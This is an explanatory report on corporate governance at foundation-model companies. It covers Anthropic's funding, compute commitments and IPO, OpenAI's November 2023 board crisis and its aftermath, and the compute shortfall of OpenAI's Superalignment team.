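# How investors, boards, researchers and commercial goals conflict in the governance of foundation-model companies

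## Investors, boards, researchers and regulators: what each wants and what each can do

Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The few companies that build the most capable models describe their purpose much as a charity would. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) compares the mission statements of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which all promise in similar words to benefit humanity. These companies also sell products in a fast-moving market and need very large sums of money to stay in it.

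Corporate governance is the set of rules, contracts and habits that settles who decides when these aims conflict. The industry's governance became front-page news in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later under a different board. Lévesque concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving the tension in favour of financial interest. Judging such a claim requires knowing what each party wants and what it can do when it doesn't get it.

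### Where the money goes

Most of the money buys computing power ("compute"), which is time on specialised chips in large data centres. A company needs compute to train new models and experiment with them, and to run the finished models for customers. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of its initial public offering (IPO).

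In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), calculated from the accounts that only $2.4 billion of the compute spending went on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, compute spending had been twice the revenue. Research costs more than serving customers, and the bill for it comes first because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. For most of the short history of foundation-model companies, investors have covered the gap between revenue and spending.

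OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it opened a for-profit arm that limited what investors could earn, saying it knew of no existing structure that would let it raise more capital and still serve its mission. In December 2024 it wrote, "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," and added that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. Lévesque cites data that put OpenAI's net loss for 2024 at $1.34 for every dollar of revenue. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, was not persuaded that the limit on returns was the obstacle. The original limit was 100 times the investment, and Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* quotes him as saying that the complaint "seems rich". The limit was high, as Dorff suggests, but a company with losses on that scale has to go back to its investors repeatedly, and they can ask for somewhat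 better terms each time. Engadget also cites a 2023 report that OpenAI had agreed to let the limit rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

Anthropic's sums are even larger. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion of that in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi. Press reports put the amount it has promised to pay suppliers at between $417 billion and $900 billion. The totals differ mainly because they count different things.

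The lowest figure, at least $417 billion, appears in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It covers chips and servers that Anthropic has committed to rent since late 2025 and must pay for however its business fares, and it excludes contracts that are only planned or that Anthropic can cancel. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. That figure appears to exclude about $161 billion that Anthropic owes for leasing chips through Broadcom, a chip designer. Adding the leases gives a little over $600 billion, the overall total that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* takes from the same newspaper. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* draws on a confidential September draft and counts six partners. Its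 total is roughly the sum of the deals it lists: $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's company xAI and about $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. Reuters reports that about 80 percent is non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom deals together make up almost exactly that share.

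Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so Tom's Hardware added up the deals listed there and got roughly $800 billion. That sum mixes minimums with maximums. It includes up to $120.5 billion for xAI's successor SpaceXAI, under a contract that Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and an estimated $125 to $150 billion of Google chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. A week later Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, some of them running to 2045. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, and that the total excludes the later Google chips. That leaves about $682 billion without such rights or conditions.

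Total commitments rose slightly again, to $900.9 billion, in an amendment of 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. That roughly equals Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, based on revenue of about $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

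These contracts matter for governance when they require a minimum payment regardless of use. If Anthropic's directors decided to slow down research for a year, the company would save very little under such a contract, even though training is the largest use of compute, because it would still pay full price for the idle chips.

### What investors and suppliers can ask for

Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms invest in an ordinary start-up. The firms buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack, and they usually insist on board seats and often on a veto over major decisions. Together, they often hold most of the votes. They want a good return within some years. If they lose confidence in a founder, they can press the board for a replacement or decline to join the next round of funding.

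Few investors can supply a company that needs tens of billions of dollars. Three that can, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run the largest cloud computing businesses, so they could provide chips as well as money. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* shows that Amazon has few of the usual shareholder powers at Anthropic but large financial ties to it. Amazon's shares carry no votes, its stake cannot exceed 12 percent, and it has neither a director nor an observer on the board. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest $20 billion more. It has also agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion, and Anthropic gets each $5 billion installment only when it reaches a set milestone in computing capacity. In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay any shortfall in cash.

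Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models, alongside rival ones. In 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales through their platforms. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Reuters, 2026) estimates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic warned investors that these partners' interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and Asianet Newsable reports that they have been unwilling to supply all the computing capacity it wants. They can do Anthropic considerable harm by allocating their chips to someone else.

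Contract terms can also make particular choices more expensive. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, gives the interest rate as 9 percent, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year. In that case, the notes may also convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price, which would dilute other shareholders. These terms can influence a discussion about whether to postpone a product even if Broadcom has no seat on the board.

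A company that needs money does not always have to give up control, because bargaining power depends on whether money or shares are scarcer, and that can change. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had to offer investors plainer terms. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors competed for shares that gave them very little say. The stock opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion.

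### Whom directors serve

A board of directors has legal authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves budgets, pay and any sale of the business. Each director has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those whose interests it exists to serve. Whose interests those are depends on the company's legal form.

| Legal form | Whom or what directors serve | May it pay profits to owners? |
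|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | The purpose in its founding documents | No |
| Ordinary corporation | The corporation and its shareholders | Yes |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | A balance of shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter | Yes |

A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to shareholders, Jens Dammann of the University of Texas explained to Engadget. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has no such restriction, and Dammann describes it as essentially "still a for-profit corporation." Maryland passed the first PBC law in 2010, and Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, followed a few years later.

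For example, a company might have a new model ready to sell when its safety staff ask for three more months of testing, a delay that would cost $1 billion. Directors of a nonprofit would have to ask whether waiting serves its purpose. Directors of an ordinary corporation may also wait, but they need a reason tied to shareholders' interests, such as the damage a faulty release would do to the brand. Directors of a PBC may wait for the public's sake even if shareholders never recover the $1 billion, or they may release the model at once, because their duty requires them to balance three interests but does not rank them. The duty therefore allows a board to protect the mission but does not force a reluctant board to do so.

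The forms diverge most clearly when someone offers to buy the company. Under a Delaware decision of 1986 about the cosmetics firm Revlon, the directors of an ordinary listed corporation must in certain conditions sell to the highest bidder. Dammann is fairly confident that the rule does not apply to PBCs, whose boards could then turn away a rich buyer with no interest in the mission. Dorff's caution is that nobody has yet tested this in court. (Who may sue when a PBC's directors strike a bad balance is a further difficulty, and it belongs with the lawsuits over OpenAI.)

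In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. If any did, the discount was too small to stop the offer price from exceeding the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic had proposed nine days before trading began.

Companies can combine these forms. A nonprofit can control a business that pays its investors, as at OpenAI, and a trust can elect directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), as at Anthropic. A mission guardian is a body, such as this nonprofit or trust, that has power over the board and the job of putting the mission ahead of investors' returns. Google DeepMind's structure is simpler because it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation.

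### Votes without ownership

Directors answer to those who elect them, who may not own most of the company. A company can issue several classes of stock, each with its own voting and financial rights.

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder holds 10 class B shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 class A shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10 percent of the company and would collect 10 percent of any dividend, but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, and can therefore choose the directors. If the company then sells 30 more class A shares to raise money, the founder's ownership falls to under 8 percent, which may matter little to the founder. But the founder's share of the vote falls to 45 percent, which is no longer enough to choose the directors alone.

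A foundation-model company often sells new shares, which dilute its founders' votes, so the founders have reason to look for a more durable form of control. The company can issue a single share that carries a fixed fraction of all votes, however many other shares it issues later. It can also create a class of shares with no votes, like Amazon's stock in Anthropic, or a class with no claim on profits whose holders' only power is to elect certain directors. Anthropic uses all three. If one holder can elect most of a listed company's directors, the stock exchange treats it as a controlled company and exempts it from some governance rules.

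Investors can lose every vote whether the special share belongs to a trust with a charitable purpose or to a founder who does not want to be overruled. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in stock.

### Those who can leave, and those who can forbid

Researchers have no formal place in this structure. Many joined for the mission, and they also want compute for their own work and some influence over what the company releases. They can resign, refuse a task, or publish what they know. They have leverage because there are few of them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and, by Mowshowitz's figures, more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee. In November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless Altman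 returned and the board resigned.

The threat of leaving worked in that episode because almost everyone made it together and they had somewhere to go. One safety researcher who resigns over a testing schedule has neither advantage, and may do better by informing the public or a regulator. Employees also don't always favour caution. The signatories at OpenAI rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast. Employees often own stock or options, so they lose money alongside outside investors when the company's value falls.

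Customers want capable models at a low price and can switch providers fairly easily. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Observer reports, and customers who pay by use can cut back at any time. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that released nothing for six months would have to rely on older models, which brought Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

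Customers can also push companies to be more careful. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that careful development has commercial value because businesses that use AI for important decisions need systems they can trust. This is surely true of reliability, which customers notice, but it is less clear that they would pay for protection against harms to other people.

Regulators can approve or block a company's actions, or sue it, but each can act only in a limited area. Anthropic could not sell stock to the public until its registration statement took effect with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of stock markets. The commission reviews whether investors get proper information and does not judge whether a model is safe. A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities and can act when someone misuses charitable assets.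 This gives attorneys general authority over OpenAI that they lack over a company with no nonprofit in its history. Dorff told Engadget that a nonprofit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose, and that control of a valuable business is one of those assets.

Some regulators matter because they oversee resources the companies need, such as electricity. A company that has its contracts and chips in place may still have to wait for a grid connection. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users of electricity, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports.

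### Authority on paper and in practice

Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to make a decision, and practical authority is the ability to make one that lasts. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but after doing so they could not keep the company together without reinstating him. Amazon, by contrast, has no formal authority over Anthropic's board, yet the directors could hardly plan a year's research without considering Amazon.

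To use their right to replace a chief executive, directors need information, most of which they get from the executives they supervise, and a successor whom the staff will accept. The company also needs enough money to withstand the consequences, which is harder when much of next year's income is already promised to suppliers. A power that nobody has used is particularly hard to assess, because it may be strong enough that others adjust to it in advance, or it may fail the first time someone tries it.

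On the day of the IPO, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". His formal position is strong, because he and six co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that come before shareholders. Whether he can keep the promise in practice depends partly on cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the IPO added roughly $79 billion. The total is about three times the commitments due in the following year, but less than half of the $447.5 billion that Infobae reports as due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could therefore probably afford to hold back its models for some months. To do so for several years, it would need steady income from customers who could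 meanwhile buy newer models elsewhere.

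## OpenAI in November 2023: the board removes the chief executive and is itself replaced

OpenAI's investors had accepted in writing that a nonprofit board could put its mission ahead of their financial interests. The board had this right under a structure created in 2019, and it relied on that structure when it dismissed Altman.

### The capped-profit company

Donations funded OpenAI for its first years. Its founders in 2015 included Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. Musk left the board in 2018 after negotiations over control, which later became an issue in his lawsuit. When the nonprofit opened its for-profit arm in March 2019, most of the staff moved there.

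OpenAI (2019) called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it and earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap was 100 times the investment, for first-round investors only. TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million. If it earned $300 million, thirty times the investment, the investor would keep all of it. The nonprofit would therefore receive nothing from a first-round stake unless OpenAI grew as very few companies ever have.

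Later investors had different limits, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them and expected to fall as the risk fell. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the limit was in "single digits now". With a limit of eight times the investment, for example, $10 million could return at most $80 million, and the nonprofit would start to benefit much earlier. The limits lasted until OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

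The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm regardless of these sums, and its directors chose their own successors. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with that mission, such as payouts.

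OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reproduces a notice that also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Shareholders can sue a company's directors and vote them out, but humanity, the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, had no such power over its board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. OpenAI's directors therefore had a lot of freedom, but because no group had elected them, no group had much reason to defend them in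 a dispute.

### Microsoft's stake without a vote

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in early 2023. By then it had committed up to $13 billion in total and held 49 percent of the for-profit arm, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The 100-times limit on returns applied to first-round investors, and Microsoft, which invested later, had a different limit. Under the 2019 deal it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission.

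Microsoft's practical authority over OpenAI was much greater than its formal authority. *Amoral Drift* reports a common belief that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment was credit for its own cloud services. The chapter also cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Crouse (2023) notes in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* that Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Researchers who moved from OpenAI to Microsoft could therefore probably have kept working with models they already knew.

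### Five days in November

On the morning of Friday 17 November the board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In 2019 the board had eight members, five of them from outside the company. By 2023 the outsiders held only half the votes, so they needed one insider to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

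At noon, on a video call with every director except Brockman, the board told Altman it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day. By Brockman's account, Murati was the only manager who had known in advance. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice. Three more people left that evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

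Microsoft publicly expressed confidence in Murati and the team but privately pressed for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. OpenAI's senior managers suggested that the directors resign. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die", and that one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the charter, and investors had signed papers that warned them of something similar, but it was alarming to several hundred people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

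By Saturday the press was reporting that the board wanted Altman back, but talks on his return failed. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati had spent her two days in office working to reinstate Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In a memo to staff, the four remaining directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft and promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

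The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. That was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. The participants disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever testified that he was unenthusiastic, that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner had suggested the idea. In a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors were in favour. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called practical obstacles.

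On Monday the employees published their letter. It had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of the day. Fan and Nguyen's figure of nearly 670 out of 700 looks like an earlier count. The signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and objected that they had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted two new lead independent directors and named Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his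 part in the dismissal.

Others added to the pressure. Some venture investors were exploring legal action, and Vinod Khosla, one of the earliest venture investors in OpenAI, called on Shear to quit. Customers approached the rivals Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI stopped functioning. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce invited OpenAI's researchers to send him their CVs and offered to match their pay. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

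The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not immediately rejoin the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left, and Taylor and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

After Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors still held three of the four votes. Nobody had the legal power to remove them, and they could have stayed in charge of whatever was left of OpenAI.

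### Why the directors acted

The board's announcement made an accusation but gave no examples. Most of the examples came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose went to trial in Oakland.

Much of the evidence came from Sutskever. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he set out his evidence in a 52-page document, alleging that Altman had a "consistent pattern of lying" and a habit of playing executives off against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors because he was discussing the matter with them, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

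Toner testified that these concerns were the starting point, but that the board had "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight persuaded the directors. Her best-known example is that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because the board was used to not being very well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) trial log.

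McCauley described similar worries, including complaints from senior managers and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

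Altman denied being dishonest, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Few of these witnesses are neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the affair, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded competing companies. But Sutskever told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, so testimony that hurt the company could have cost him a lot of money. Four people who dealt with Altman in different roles described him similarly, but their accounts are not fully independent, since Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" and the directors had read Sutskever's document.

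Many early reports described the dismissal as a fight about safety. Fried and Reiter collect several reports that the directors feared Altman was commercialising OpenAI's products too fast. He had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

The outside review by the law firm WilmerHale contradicts this version. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate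 removal".

Taylor and Summers, who commissioned WilmerHale's review, had both joined the board in the settlement that reinstated Altman. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the interviews. The summary does not simply vindicate Altman, because WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, which means the directors did believe he had not been candid with them.

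The testimony and the review can be reconciled. Toner and McCauley complained that they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they did not believe, at a time when, in McCauley's words, the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". They did not claim that one dangerous product had made them act. On this account, candour mattered so much to them because of safety, even if no particular safety dispute set off the dismissal.

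Musk's lawyer made an allegation that would link the two more closely, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony assumed that the allegation was true. Three years later, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still describes the dynamics behind the dismissal as contested.

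### Why a board with full authority lost

*Amoral Drift* emphasizes equity most, arguing that OpenAI had guarded against ordinary shareholders but had given large financial stakes to the employees and supplier it could not do without. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders".

Employees had a strong financial reason to want the dismissal reversed quickly. A sale of their shares was pending in November 2023, and they had had few earlier chances to cash out. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employee shares and considering whether to value their own OpenAI shares at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, with Thrive Capital as the buyer, the price valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Ignoring dilution, an employee with shares worth $1 million at the old price could now sell them for about $2.8 million.

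The chapter presents its account of motives as speculation, and some signatories had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report that SarkariForms reposted. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Employees could have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board, concern for colleagues or concern for their shares, so the count of 747 doesn't show how common each motive was.

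Equity also does not explain why the threat to leave was believable, since employees' shares in OpenAI would have been worth little after a mass departure. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because it let them move together and keep the same boss. So many rivals were recruiting that most of the staff could have found work without the offer, but they would have been scattered among several companies.

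The offer also undermined the directors' case. They could accept the end of OpenAI if it served the mission, but if the same people resumed the same research inside Microsoft, the world would have the same technology without a nonprofit board overseeing it. Microsoft could wait, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Nobody knows how many employees would have left. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and The Irish Times reports that the board was at one point prepared to take that risk.

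The directors probably lost support by explaining so little. They had 52 pages of evidence but gave the staff only a sentence about candour. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". A fuller explanation might have satisfied Shear and given undecided employees a reason to wait, but it is less clear that it would have changed the result. Sutskever had compiled the evidence and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, yet both signed the letter once they thought the choice was between Altman and the collapse of the company.

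Poor preparation made all of this worse. WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, although the announcement had referred to "a deliberative review process". The directors expected to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise it. In his deposition, Sutskever attributed the rush to the board's inexperience, according to TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was 'rushed'* (2025). He avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff.

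A better-prepared board would have made sure of Altman's successor before removing him. Murati turned against the decision almost at once, and Shear accepted the job without having seen the evidence. The board might also have spoken to Microsoft, whose servers OpenAI could not operate without, and had a statement for employees ready by Friday afternoon. But the board had reason to keep its plan secret. Directors who did not trust Altman to tell them the truth would hardly want him to hear of it, and each additional person who knew made it more likely that he would.

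Preparation was the only one of these weaknesses that the board fully controlled. Better planning could have slowed the revolt and perhaps kept Murati on the board's side, but employees would still have held shares and Microsoft would still have been able to hire them. It is impossible to measure how much each weakness contributed from a single case in which everything went wrong within five days.

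Fried and Reiter argue that directors who answer to nobody can cause "double trouble", harming both their own mission and investors. In their view, the board nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, and the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety eventually left while Altman stayed. They doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis.

The danger to investors was real but passed quickly. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers, and the share sale three months later went through at almost three times the earlier valuation. The harm to the mission is harder to judge. Sutskever and Murati did not leave until 2024, and they may have left for unrelated reasons. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors may have had motives other than safety.

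OpenAI designed its structure so that directors could stop a profitable system they believed was dangerous. If WilmerHale was right about the board's reasons, the events of November 2023 did not test whether this would work. Employees might have reacted differently to a documented hazard than to an unexplained dismissal, or they might have resisted just as hard, because cancelling a product would also threaten the value of their shares.

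### The board that followed

The settlement changed the board's members but not its legal powers. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and its directors could still dismiss the chief executive. But directors considering another dismissal would know how employees and Microsoft had responded to the first. TIME described the board OpenAI began to build as more suited to a high-growth company than to a laboratory worried about dangerous AI. Toner and McCauley concluded that companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

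On 29 November, OpenAI promised staff a more diverse board with expertise "from technology to safety to policy". When the review ended in March 2024, Altman regained his board seat and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board tightened its policy on conflicts of interest, opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created a committee on mission and strategy. These measures could help a future board hear about problems earlier and from more people, not only through a long memo from the chief scientist.

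Campbell was still worried after Altman's return. She told the jury that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they had replaced.

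## OpenAI's safety researchers and the product schedule, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, a research group with no product to sell. The team worked on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Developers relied heavily on people to rate a model's answers, a method that fails once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave the team four years to find methods that would work for "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than humans. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, co-led the team.

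The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so it needed chips as much as it needed people.

### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than a promise of a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by then, it was promising 200, or 50 a year if it spread them evenly. Once the company used 2,500 units a year, those 50 would be 2 percent of the total.

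The announcement was also vague about who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. In August 2024, after US senators asked about the compute promise, Altman wrote that it applied to safety work across the company.

The Superalignment team itself got little computing power on any reading of OpenAI's promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" capacity. Managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. The team did publish some work, including an experiment in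 which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Even 1 or 2 percent might have been consistent with the promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect, for example, 5 percent a year or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, well before the fourth year. The promise set no amount for any quarter, so Leike could not point to a quarter in which the company had broken it.

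Five people told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts may be right. Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, and the sources considered him the only team member with enough standing to win an argument about chips. The sources were anonymous and, being close to the team, may have overrated what it deserved, but Leike said much the same under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

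### The resignations of May 2024

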